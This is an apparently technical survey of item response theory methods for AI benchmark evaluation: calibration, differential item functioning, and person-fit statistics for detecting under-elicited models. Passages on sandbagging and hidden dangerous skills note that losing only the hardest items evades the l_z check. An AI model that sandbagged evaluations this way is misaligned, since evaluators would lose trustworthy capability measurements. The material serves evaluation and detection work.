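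These items weigh most in the ability estimate, so an evaluator who picked the 25 "best" items for a short test without using priors would be choosing largely on luck. Even with priors, the items lost about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination in the second half.

Split-half checks measure only random error, because a random split usually puts models from the same family in both halves, and every model answered under the same settings. An item could discriminate equally well in both halves and still work differently for a model family outside the sample or under another prompt.

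### How the estimation tools compare

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of software for this task in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks, simulated answers under three item response models, and checked how well four estimation tools recovered the known values in 18,000 conditions. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network estimator.

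No tool was suitable for every benchmark. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut cites the study as showing that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026), the R package mirt, which uses marginal maximum likelihood, failed to converge on four of six leaderboard benchmarks, even with results from 2,211 models. In the paper's simulations, the variational package py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other tools. The paper proposes a new algorithm, which ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative on these benchmarks.

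Non-normally distributed abilities are a realistic concern. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, the fitted abilities had a skewness of −0.98, which reflects a long tail of weak models.

Small cohorts are less of a problem for the one-parameter model. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, in which only 30% or 60% of the 90 possible combinations had been run. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Since the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, this implies a typical error of about 0.4 logits. That is small enough to rank the tasks but too large to measure a moderate loss on one of them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 well-chosen models give stable difficulties. That may be enough to describe a whole benchmark, but the error on each item would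 still be at least 0.6 logits by the calculation above.

### Using answer probabilities

An evaluator who can't find more models can try to get more information from each one. On a multiple-choice item, some models report the probability they assign to each option. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability of the correct option, q, in place of the usual 1 or 0. The quantity to maximise keeps the same form,

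Σ [q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)],

so models that report probabilities and models with only right or wrong answers can share one calibration.

Recording a model's probability of choosing the correct option is less noisy than recording whether one answer was right. If a model would choose the correct option 73% of the time, a single answer is recorded as 1 or 0, while the probability is recorded as 0.73. In one simulation, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The size of this gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level for the simulation.

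Adding models with right-or-wrong answers to an initial 100 models with probabilities increased the error at first, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong answers the same weight as the probabilities.

The approach also assumes that both kinds of data have the same average for a given ability, but often they don't. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option on every question has an average of 0.6, but it scores 100% if it always picks the most probable option. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models on two public leaderboards. Ability estimates tended to be higher on the leaderboard that recorded right-or-wrong answers, and this scoring effect explained a substantial part of the difference. An evaluator who mixed the two sources carelessly could mistake a difference in scoring for an elicitation loss.

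Many commercial models don't report probabilities, and when a model reasons before answering, the probability of an option immediately after the prompt is not the probability that the model will choose it as its final answer. The share of correct answers over repeated attempts is an alternative that works for any model. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, already requires five attempts per task.

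### When the calibrating models are under-elicited

Priors, better software and answer probabilities all reduce random error. They do nothing about losses among the calibrating models, which bias the item parameters.

Suppose an item has a true difficulty of 0 but lowers affected models' log-odds of answering correctly by 2 logits, perhaps because of its answer format. The analyst knows from other items that all the calibrating models have ability 0. The item's estimated difficulty then depends on how many of these models are affected.

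| Share of calibrating models affected | Estimated difficulty (true value 0) | Apparent loss of a new affected model (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 75% | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The loss can't be detected from the models' answers if all of them share it. If half of them do, the item looks 0.80 logits too easy for a model without the loss.

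Estimated discrimination can be too high or too low, depending on which models are under-elicited. Take a weak model with ability −1, a strong model with ability 1 and an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Suppose under-elicitation lowers the weak model's logit of success from −1 to −3, while the strong model's stays at 1. The fitted discrimination doubles to 2, so the item appears unusually good at separating models and gets extra weight. Awkward formats could have this effect if they mostly hurt weaker models.

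If only the strong model loses 2 logits, for example because it refuses the question, both models have a logit of −1 and the fitted discrimination is 0. Many analysts would then discard the item as uninformative, and sometimes they would be right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys. An analyst can't tell a wrong key from refusals by the strongest models using the answers alone, but can usually tell by reading a few transcripts.

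Takayama and Shimizu's calibration of MMLU may contain a real example. Discrimination was zero for 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions, compared with 5 of 193 questions on government and politics. Nearly all the data came from a leaderboard that measured the probability of each option without letting the model work through the problem first. Strong models may have done little better than weak ones on many of the mathematics questions because neither could work through the calculations. The same questions may well distinguish strong models from weak ones when the models are allowed to reason.

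A calibrating model that loses the same amount on every item does much less harm, because its ability estimate absorbs the loss. The main dangers are losses on only some items and errors in the data. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose task-level files contradicted their reported scores. One, by Gemini 3 Pro, had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Bulut removed both runs, but only 41 of the original 168 runs had a reported score that allowed this check.

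### Choosing the models, the condition and the number of parameters

The cohort should cover a wide range of ability, because it is hard to estimate an item's difficulty if the item is trivial or impossible for every model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* ranks the available models, divides the ranking into roughly equal intervals, picks one model from each, and adds a few from the top and bottom. An evaluator studying elicitation should also choose models from several developers, since models from the same developer are more likely to share refusals and formatting problems.

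It is best to leave the model under test and its close relatives out of the calibration. Hofmann and colleagues did this for the six models they evaluated, and also excluded models trained further after pretraining, which left 102 models. If relatives with the same loss remain in the cohort, part of that loss ends up in the item difficulties. For the same reason, the evaluator should hold the item parameters fixed when estimating the new model's ability, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does.

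The calibrating models should answer under the best condition the evaluator can specify, with enough tokens, the necessary tools and a format they handle well. An item's difficulty then reflects the task itself as closely as possible, and losses under worse conditions can be measured against it. Giving every model the same settings doesn't guarantee that each answers under its best condition. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, which is ample for a model that answers directly but could cut off one that reasons at length. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used each provider's default reasoning effort, or medium effort if there was no default, so its difficulties describe tasks at ordinary effort.

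Public leaderboard data are cheaper, but they usually don't separate the effect of the model from that of the condition it was tested in. In Bulut's data, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Where models and scaffolds overlapped, the scaffold accounted for an estimated 14% of the variation in ability (interval 2% to 39%). Scaffold effects also differed between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's agent, but GPT-4o scored 26% with that agent and 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Running even a few calibrating models in two conditions would help separate model effects from condition effects.

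The right number of item parameters depends on the cohort and the purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that the two-parameter model fitted better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those of the one-parameter model. The one-parameter model is usually the safer choice when only a few dozen language models have been tested, or when only their ranking matters. It is less suitable for finding affected items, because an item with unusual discrimination can appear to disadvantage a group whose average ability differs from the others'.

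With about 170 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all items discriminate equally on each of their eight benchmarks. The one-parameter model still scored better on seven of them by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Adding a third parameter for guessing improved the fit on only one benchmark, by a more lenient criterion, and adding a fourth for careless errors did not improve it on any. Two parameters with priors therefore seem a reasonable limit for this many models.

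Multiple-choice items still need an allowance for guessing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* sets it in advance instead of estimating it, using

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is 1/k for an item with k options and 0 for a free-text item. This adds no parameters to estimate. However, it also rules out success probabilities below chance, so it will fit poorly if a model deliberately avoids correct answers.

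Before relying on a calibration, an evaluator can simulate answers from the fitted model, calibrate again on those answers and compare the new estimates with the old ones, as Jiang and colleagues advise (reported by Bulut). This tests only random error, because the simulated models have no elicitation losses. The evaluator can extend this check by giving some of the simulated models a known loss on certain items and measuring how much of that loss shows up in the estimated difficulties.

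## Finding items that under-elicit some models more than others

Calibration gives each item a single difficulty for all models. If an item under-elicits only some models, that difficulty is too low for them and too high for the rest. Analysts can look for such items with a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. They define the groups or conditions to compare, choose anchor items, and estimate how much harder each remaining item is for one group at equal ability. They then test whether chance could explain the difference, correcting for the number of tests, and read the flagged items to find the cause.

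### Defining the groups and choosing anchors

The suspected cause of under-elicitation should determine which groups are compared. If a structured answer format mainly hurts open-weight models, for example, the natural comparison is between open-weight and commercial models. Each group also needs enough models, which is a serious constraint. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for DIF between developers in the HarmBench results of 81 models. Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, met their minimum of eight models per developer.

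Sometimes nobody knows which models belong in which group. For example, outsiders rarely know which models saw a benchmark's questions in training. Release dates are a poor guide, because newer models have had more exposure to the questions but are also more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's performance on a question's original wording and on a paraphrase. A model that memorised the question should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should do equally well on both. An evaluator can study elicitation in a similar way, by testing the same models under two conditions instead of comparing two groups of models.

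When no items have a format that rules out the suspected cause, analysts often use the answers to choose anchors. In a procedure called purification, they test each item using all the others as anchors, remove the flagged items from the anchor set, and repeat with the remaining anchors until the set stops changing.

Purification works best when few items have DIF. Chen and colleagues warn that if many do, those items can mask each other's DIF and make items without DIF appear to have it. The p-values from the last round are also unreliable, because their calculation doesn't account for using the same answers to choose the anchors.

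More anchors make the comparison more precise. If all items are estimated equally well, a single anchor raises the standard error of each shift by 41%, while ten anchors raise it by 5%.

### One item worked through

In an invented example, 40 commercial and 40 open-weight models take a test in which some items require a JSON answer. The evaluator suspects that one of these items is too hard for the open-weight models. The evaluator uses the free-text items as anchors and sorts the models into three bands by their scores on those items.

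| Score on the anchors | Commercial models, right / wrong | Open-weight models, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 6 | 3 / 17 |
| Middle | 9 / 5 | 4 / 8 |
| High | 14 / 2 | 5 / 3 |

Overall, 68% of the commercial models and 30% of the open-weight models solve the item, a gap of 1.58 logits. Part of this gap reflects ability, because half of the open-weight models are in the low band, compared with a quarter of the commercial ones.

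The Mantel–Haenszel method compares the two groups only within bands. For band j, let Aⱼ and Bⱼ be the numbers of commercial models that answer right and wrong, Cⱼ and Dⱼ the same numbers for open-weight models, and Nⱼ the total. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio,

α = Σ(AⱼDⱼ/Nⱼ) / Σ(BⱼCⱼ/Nⱼ) = 6.79 / 1.79 = 3.80.

Its natural logarithm is 1.34, so the item is an estimated 1.34 logits harder for open-weight models than for commercial models with similar anchor scores. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 2.37.

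To test the shift, the evaluator works out how many commercial models would solve the item if group made no difference. In the low band, 7 of the 30 models solve it and 10 of the 30 are commercial, so the expected number is 10 × 7/30 = 2.33. The three bands together give 22, compared with 27 observed. As Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, set out, the test statistic is

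(|ΣAⱼ − ΣE(Aⱼ)| − ½)² / ΣVar(Aⱼ) = 4.5² / 3.83 = 5.29.

Without DIF, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.02.

Guidelines from ETS, a large US testing organisation, classify a shift below 0.41 logits (an odds ratio of 1.5) as negligible and one above 0.69 (an odds ratio of 2) as large. The estimate here, 1.34 logits, is large, but its interval includes negligible values. Because the bands are wide, models in the same band also still differ somewhat in ability. If the open-weight models in a band are slightly weaker than the commercial ones, part of the estimated shift reflects that difference.

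Testing the same models in both formats removes the need for matching. Let P₁ be a model's probability of solving the item in free text and P₂ its probability in JSON. In the one-parameter model, the chance of solving only the free-text version, divided by the chance of solving only the JSON version, is

P₁(1 − P₂) / [(1 − P₁)P₂] = e^γ,

where γ is the loss from the JSON format. The model's ability cancels out, and so does anything it happens to know about this particular question.

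Suppose 14 of the 40 open-weight models solve only the free-text version and 3 solve only the JSON version. The estimated loss from the JSON format is ln(14/3) = 1.54 logits. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The 23 models that get both versions right or both wrong do not affect the estimate.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) makes this kind of paired comparison between Chinese and English versions of the same items. It does not present the results as conventional DIF, because the comparison doesn't adjust for ability. A DIF analysis removes any loss common to all items, but a paired difference includes it, which is an advantage for an evaluator interested in elicitation.

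### Other ways to test the shift

The Mantel–Haenszel method assumes the same odds ratio in every band. A format that troubles only weak models would violate this assumption, a pattern known as non-uniform DIF. Logistic regression can detect it by fitting

logit P = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG,

where R is the score on the other items and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The coefficient β₂ measures a constant shift, and β₃ measures how the shift changes with the score.

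A likelihood-ratio test uses the item response model instead of raw scores. The analyst fits the model once with the item's difficulty equal in both groups and once with it free to differ, keeping each anchor's difficulty equal across groups both times. The analyst then compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with the same chi-squared distribution, so a gain of more than 1.92 is significant at the 5% level.

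Regularized methods estimate all the shifts together and select the anchors along the way. They minimise

−log L + λ Σ|γⱼ|,

where L is the likelihood and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes small shifts to exactly zero, so the items with zero shifts become the anchors. Analysts try several values of λ, usually choose one with the Bayesian information criterion, and may then refit the selected model without the penalty, which would otherwise make the remaining shifts too small. Chen and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the choice of λ and that the method gives no valid p-value for an individual item. Their own method, which sets the median shift to zero when discriminations are equal, does provide p-values without known anchors. Both approaches still assume that enough items are free of DIF.

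### False alarms

An evaluator who tests 187 sound items at the 5% level should expect about nine false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The evaluator ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags every item up to that rank.

With 50 tested items, the threshold is 0.001 at rank 1 and 0.022 at rank 22. The JSON item's p-value is just below 0.022, so the procedure flags it only if many other items also have small p-values. An estimated loss of 1.34 logits can therefore go unflagged even with 80 models. If twice as many models gave answers in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.0005, and the procedure would flag the item at any rank.

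The procedure relies on correct p-values, but these may be wrong when models are related. In the earlier example of model families, 192 models gave about as much information as 77 independent ones. Standard errors that ignored this would be too small by a factor of 1.6, and a nominal 5% test would produce false alarms about 21% of the time. Stewart and colleagues set their cut-off by simulating 5,000 sets of answers without DIF, but simulations in which models answer independently cannot reproduce the dependence within families.

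Another check is to run the analysis on groups that should not differ. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues did this in their study of DIF between humans and chatbots, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026). They used a chemistry test with 22 items and 931 students, and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam with 40 items and more than 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the exam items, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

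As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of humans 50 times. Mantel–Haenszel flagged many items once or twice and a few up to five times, and they concluded that it was too noisy to use alone. That conclusion seems too harsh, because a 5% test would flag each sound item 2.5 times on average in 50 runs. About 15 of the 62 items would reach four flags by chance, but only five did. Logistic regression flagged no exam items in these runs, but it flagged three chemistry items 8 to 11 times each. Those three items barely correlated with the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend using logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20.

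The check also misses a larger problem, which is that the 120 chatbot runs came from only six models, whereas the human samples contained different people. If one chatbot always misreads a diagram, the analysis counts its error 20 times. A better check for language models would randomly split whole model families into two groups, so that all runs of a model stay together.

The direction of each shift also needs checking. Logistic regression and Mantel–Haenszel gave opposite directions for all 20 items that both flagged, which looks like a sign error. On chemistry item 6, students scored 91.8% and chatbots 47.9%, although the two groups had similar overall scores. Logistic regression classified the item as harder for chatbots, which fits these figures, while Mantel–Haenszel classified it as easier.

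### When the groups are unknown

A tendency to refuse or to sandbag may not follow developer, size or any other known label. Latent-class methods try to find the groups from the answers. They assume that each model belongs to one of several hidden classes, with its own item difficulties, and write the probability of a model's answers as

P(y) = Σ_g π_g P(y | class g),

where π_g is the share of models in class g. The analyst compares solutions with different numbers of classes, assigns each model to its most probable class, and then looks for DIF between the classes. The algorithm can stop at an inferior solution, so it should start from many different values.

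Cho, Suh and Lee (2016), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Latent DIF Analysis*, show why known labels may be inadequate. They analysed 316 people's answers to 24 questions about whether they would curse, scold or shout in annoying situations, and found two classes, one more inclined to shout and the other to curse and scold. An earlier analysis had found DIF between men and women, but gender had no detectable relation to these classes. An evaluator who compares models only by developer could similarly miss the relevant grouping.

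These methods need a lot of data. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models*, simulated 25-item tests in which 10 items had DIF. With 500 test-takers, 10% of them in the affected class, their regularized method found 79% of the affected items. When the affected class made up 30%, it found nearly all of them. The method was much worse at identifying which test-takers were affected. In the 10% condition, it put 8.9% of test-takers in the wrong class, compared with the 10% error rate from assigning everyone to the unaffected class.

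Few cohorts of language models have 500 members. Wallin and Huang also caution that hidden classes may be an artifact of fitting the statistical model to an unusual distribution of ability, and they recommend treating the results as exploratory unless outside information confirms the classes. For language models, that information could come from refusal rates or transcripts.

### The same models in two languages

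The largest of these DIF analyses of language models compares languages. Dhar and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated versions of MGSM (mathematics) and Global MMLU (general knowledge). They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language, used the anchor items to align each language's scale with the English scale, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the remaining items.

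| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages, including English | 11 | 7 |
| Average share of tested items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Mean absolute shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

The mean shifts appear to cover all tested items, including those without significant DIF. For a model with an even chance of solving an item, they correspond to a change of about 22 percentage points across both benchmarks, and about 38 points on the flagged items. Some of this is noise, because averaging absolute values does not cancel random errors. With about 100 models, random error alone would produce a mean absolute shift of roughly 0.25 logits on items of medium difficulty, which is far less than the reported shifts.

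This design closely resembles a test of two elicitation conditions. The prompt changes, and some items become harder relative to others. The same models answer both versions, so differences in training or size between two groups of models cannot explain these shifts. However, translation changes more than a typical format change, because a mistranslation can alter the question and reading Swahili is itself an ability that a model may lack.

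On MGSM, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the 63 items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, and tested the other 187. They used the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the rest, which makes false alarms more likely because items that look unstable by chance stay in the tested set. The effect is probably small. Even if an analyst picked as anchors the quarter of items with the smallest shifts in the comparison being tested, and no item had DIF, the false-alarm rate among the remaining items would only rise from 5% to 6.7%.

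A more serious problem is that an item's rank can stay stable even if translation makes the item considerably harder. An item that nearly every model solves in every language, for example, will stay near the easy end of the ranking. Its difficulty is also hard to estimate, so it provides little information about how much a language affects a typical item. An evaluator could choose the anchors using half of the models, test the items on the other half, and check whether the results change with a different set of anchors.

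This matters most in Swahili, where 69% of the tested Global MMLU items had significant DIF, or about half of all items including the anchors. Anchors chosen from the answers are least reliable when so many items are affected. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from specific items rather than from the language itself. Their results show large differences between items, but they cannot rule out a language-wide loss as well.

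The share of flagged items is also an imperfect measure of how much translation affects difficulty. On Global MMLU, STEM had the highest share, 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Yet difficulty rankings were more consistent across languages in science subjects, including medicine, than in other subjects. The two measures can disagree because a significance test depends on both the size of the shift in difficulty and how precisely each difficulty is estimated.

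### Answer labels and scoring

The latent-space approach, which places models and items in a shared space, can reveal problem items without predefined groups. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* applies it to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Items from the same task often clustered by their correct answer. In a navigation task, for example, the 105 items with the answer "Yes" were separated from the 145 with "No".

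In the raw results, this can be extreme. On a task about who is telling the truth, a model called BgGPT solved all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Both scored about 50%, as a model that always gave the same answer would, so we can learn almost nothing about their reasoning from their scores. We can't confirm that each model always gave the same answer, because the data record only whether each answer was correct.

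To see whether scoring contributes to such patterns, the researchers tested 18 open-weight models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks. They showed the models the same prompt with labelled options and scored it by comparing the probabilities of either the labels, such as "(B)", or the full option texts. They then measured how often neighbouring items shared the same correct position or label, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Scoring labels raised this measure by 0.09, or by 0.06 without the smallest model. Displaying the labels while scoring the text did not raise it.

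This is good evidence that scoring affects which items a model appears to solve. It doesn't separate a preference for particular letters from an effect of length, since option texts are longer than labels and the researchers did not adjust for this. When they reassigned the labels, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19%.

The effect on rankings can be large. In the BBH data, a Phi variant and a DeepSeek variant differed by only 14 correct answers. Removing the estimated effect of the correct-answer category from every model's score moved the Phi variant down from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek variant up from 344th to 97th.

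The 18-model experiment gives a reason not to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one. Rankings from label scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings from scoring unlabelled option texts, and adjusting for label effects lowered it to 0.90. Text scoring isn't a perfect measure of ability either, but the result shows that estimating a format's effect from the answers and removing it can't replace testing the models in another format.

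### Lost performance or a second ability

A flagged item may have nothing wrong with it. Ackerman and Ma describe DIF as the result of a second ability. If an item requires both θ₁, the ability the test should measure, and θ₂, another ability, a simple model is

logit P = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d,

where a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the item depends on each ability and d how easy it is. Two groups with the same θ₁ will have different success rates on the item if they differ in θ₂. In one of their examples, nine items measured almost only θ₁ and a tenth measured almost only θ₂. The item properties were identical in both groups, but the groups' averages on θ₂ differed by 2. An analysis with a single ability gave the tenth item a difficulty of 1.73 in one group and about −2 in the other.

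The JSON item could have the same explanation. If it depends on θ₂ with a₂ = 1, and open-weight models are 1.34 lower on θ₂ than commercial models with the same θ₁, the item will be about 1.34 logits harder for the open-weight models. An elicitation loss of 1.34 logits would look much the same, and no DIF test on one set of answers can distinguish the two explanations. This is the main objection to reading DIF as under-elicitation.

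The HarmBench audit shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. Stewart and colleagues first matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single refusal score and found DIF on a few items. Most of these items no longer showed DIF when they matched the models on narrower scores, such as refusal of direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, or requests for copyrighted text. A statistical model with three separate abilities also predicted held-out answers better than the best single-ability model (log-loss of 0.258 versus 0.322).

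This fits the idea that the benchmark measures several abilities, but narrower matching would also hide an elicitation problem. If a format problem lowered the scores of one developer's models equally on every copyright item, matching on copyright scores would remove the flags. Stewart and colleagues accept that their result doesn't rule out differences between developers within a domain.

Changing only the suspected cause gives better evidence. In the paired comparison of free text and JSON, the question is the same in both versions, so any ability that the content requires cancels out. Models that succeed in free text and fail in JSON evidently have the knowledge. The reference group should take both versions too, because a new format can change the task. For instance, turning a multiple-choice item into a free-text one removes the chance to eliminate wrong options. If the commercial models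 lost 0.20 logits in JSON and the open-weight models lost 1.54, the difference would be 1.34 logits, which would agree with the Mantel–Haenszel estimate.

One could still call writing valid JSON a second ability. Whether its absence counts as an elicitation loss depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Cho and colleagues distinguish tests that measure several abilities on purpose from tests that do so by accident. A chemistry test that requires answers in JSON measures JSON skill by accident, so a failure caused by invalid JSON is an elicitation loss. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can operate software through structured commands, the same failure reflects the ability of interest.

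This kind of experiment would help with several cases from the human–chatbot study. Two chemistry experts reviewed the items that logistic regression had flagged. They linked the chatbots' relative strengths to rule-based questions, including one designed to catch a common misconception. The items harder for chatbots involved incomplete diagrams, subtle wording or calculations with several steps. The experts' explanations are only hypotheses, because they knew the direction of each shift beforehand and did not review unflagged items.

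Poor elicitation may instead explain the results on some of these items. The researchers attached the whole test as a PDF and asked each chatbot for a list of final answers, which may have discouraged step-by-step work. An evaluator could present the calculation items one at a time and ask for the working. If the chatbots then solved them, the original shift would mostly reflect poor elicitation. For the diagram items, the evaluator could supply a written description. If the chatbots then answered correctly, that would show they knew the chemistry but had trouble with the image, provided the description did not give away part of the answer.

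A similar test works for translated items. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing flagged items. If a new translation eliminates the shift, the old wording caused it. If the shift remains after several good translations, it is more likely to reflect a real difference in what the models can do in that language.

A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. If models do equally badly in both formats, they may lack the ability, or both versions may share another problem, such as a topic that triggers refusals.

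## Checking whether one model's answers fit its estimated ability

A DIF analysis needs two groups of models, or one set of models tested under two conditions. An evaluator with only one new model's answers to a set of calibrated items can still check whether those answers are consistent with each other. A model that solves hard items should also solve most of the easy ones, and if it doesn't, something other than ability has probably affected its answers. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable such a pattern is.

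### The l_z statistic

One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It takes the log-likelihood ℓ of a model's answers, the quantity that ability estimation maximises, and standardizes it using the mean and variance expected at that ability:

l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ)) / √Var(ℓ).

If wᵢ = log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)) is the logit of success on item i, the two parts can be written, as in Sinharay (2026), *Simplicity Above Elegance*, as

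ℓ − E(ℓ) = Σ (yᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ and Var(ℓ) = Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ).

Failing an easy item (where w is large and positive) or solving a hard one (where w is large and negative) lowers l_z. An item that the model has an even chance of solving has w = 0, so the model's result on it doesn't affect l_z.

Take five items with equal discrimination and a model whose ability we fix at 0.

| Difficulty | w | P | Pattern A | Pattern B |
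|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.88 | right | wrong |
| −1 | 1 | 0.73 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | right | right |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | wrong | right |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | wrong | right |

The sum of w over the solved items is 3 for pattern A and −3 for pattern B. This sum has an expected value of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 1.11, so l_z is (3 − 1.99)/1.11 = 0.91 for pattern A and (−3 − 1.99)/1.11 = −4.49 for pattern B. Both patterns have three correct answers and give the same ability estimate, but a model of ability 0 would produce pattern A about once in 5 tests and pattern B about once in 1,900.

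On a long test, l_z computed at the true ability approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so flagging values below −1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Five items are far too few for this approximation. A model of ability 0 would get an l_z of −4.49 or lower on about one in 970 such tests, while the normal approximation gives about one in 280,000.

### Correcting for an estimated ability

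In practice, the evaluator has to estimate ability from the same answers. The estimate adapts to those answers, so they look more probable than they would at the true ability, and l_z varies less than a standard normal variable. The usual cutoff then flags too few models, even on long tests. Snijders derived a correction in 2001, and Sinharay gives a simpler version of it, which reduces the variance to

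Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − (Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ)² / I(θ),

where Pᵢ′ is the slope of the success probability at the estimated ability and I(θ) is the Fisher information. In the one-parameter model, Pᵢ′ is simply Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ).

The correction matters most when the test is too easy or too hard for the model. On a test with equal numbers of items at the five difficulties above, the correction is zero for a model of ability 0, because the easy and hard items balance. For a model of ability 2, it removes 47% of the variance. Without it, a check with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would flag only about 1.2% of such models on a long test of this kind. Strong language models often take tests that are easy for them, so an evaluator should apply the correction.

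Short tests can have the opposite problem. In Sinharay's simulations of 12-item tests, a corrected statistic that should have flagged 1% of sound test-takers flagged 1.7% when it used the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability. With another common estimator, it flagged 1.6% in a widely used R package and 1.2% after Sinharay removed an unnecessary term from the package's formula.

All these rates assume the item parameters are known exactly. A few dozen calibrating models can't determine them exactly, so it is safer to set the cutoff from the l_z values of real comparison models than from the normal distribution.

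### Why the same loss can look normal or extreme

The value of l_z depends on which correct answers a model loses and how many. The model in the earlier example took a test of 100 items, with 20 at each difficulty. It could solve 60 of them but loses 20 of those correct answers, which lowers its estimated ability from 0.59 to −0.59. The table gives the corrected l_z for four ways of losing 20 answers.

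| Where the 20 losses fall | Solved at difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| The easiest items it could solve | 0, 15, 13, 8, 4 | −8.0 |
| About a third of the solvable items at each difficulty | 13, 11, 8, 5, 3 | −2.5 |
| An equal loss in logits on every item | 16, 12, 7, 4, 1 | 0.0 |
| The hardest items it could solve | 19, 16, 5, 0, 0 | 3.3 |

An evaluator who flags values below −1.64 would catch the first two cases and miss the others. The third is the uniform loss that an evaluator can't detect from a model's answers alone. In the fourth, the answers follow the order of difficulty more closely than they normally would by chance. This could easily happen if a model hides a dangerous skill, because the tasks that demonstrate such a skill are often the hardest in the test. A two-sided test would flag the high value, but it would also flag any model that happens to answer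 unusually consistently.

The table also shows that l_z can't measure the missing ability. The model has lost 1.18 logits in every row, but l_z ranges from −8.0 to 3.3.

l_z can't detect misfit when all items are equally difficult. In the one-parameter model, once ability is set to its maximum-likelihood estimate, the numerator of l_z equals the expected total difficulty of the solved items minus their actual total difficulty. If every item has the same difficulty, the actual total depends only on how many items were solved, not which ones. The numerator and the corrected variance are then always zero, so l_z is undefined.

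A narrow range of difficulties can be nearly as bad. *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* (Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues, 2007) simulated test-takers of ability 1 on a 121-item test and replaced 36 of each one's answers with ones that had only a 20% chance of being correct. l_z flagged every test-taker when difficulties ranged from −2.7 to 2.7 (with a false-alarm rate of about 5%), but only 4% of them when the range was 0.7 logits wide.

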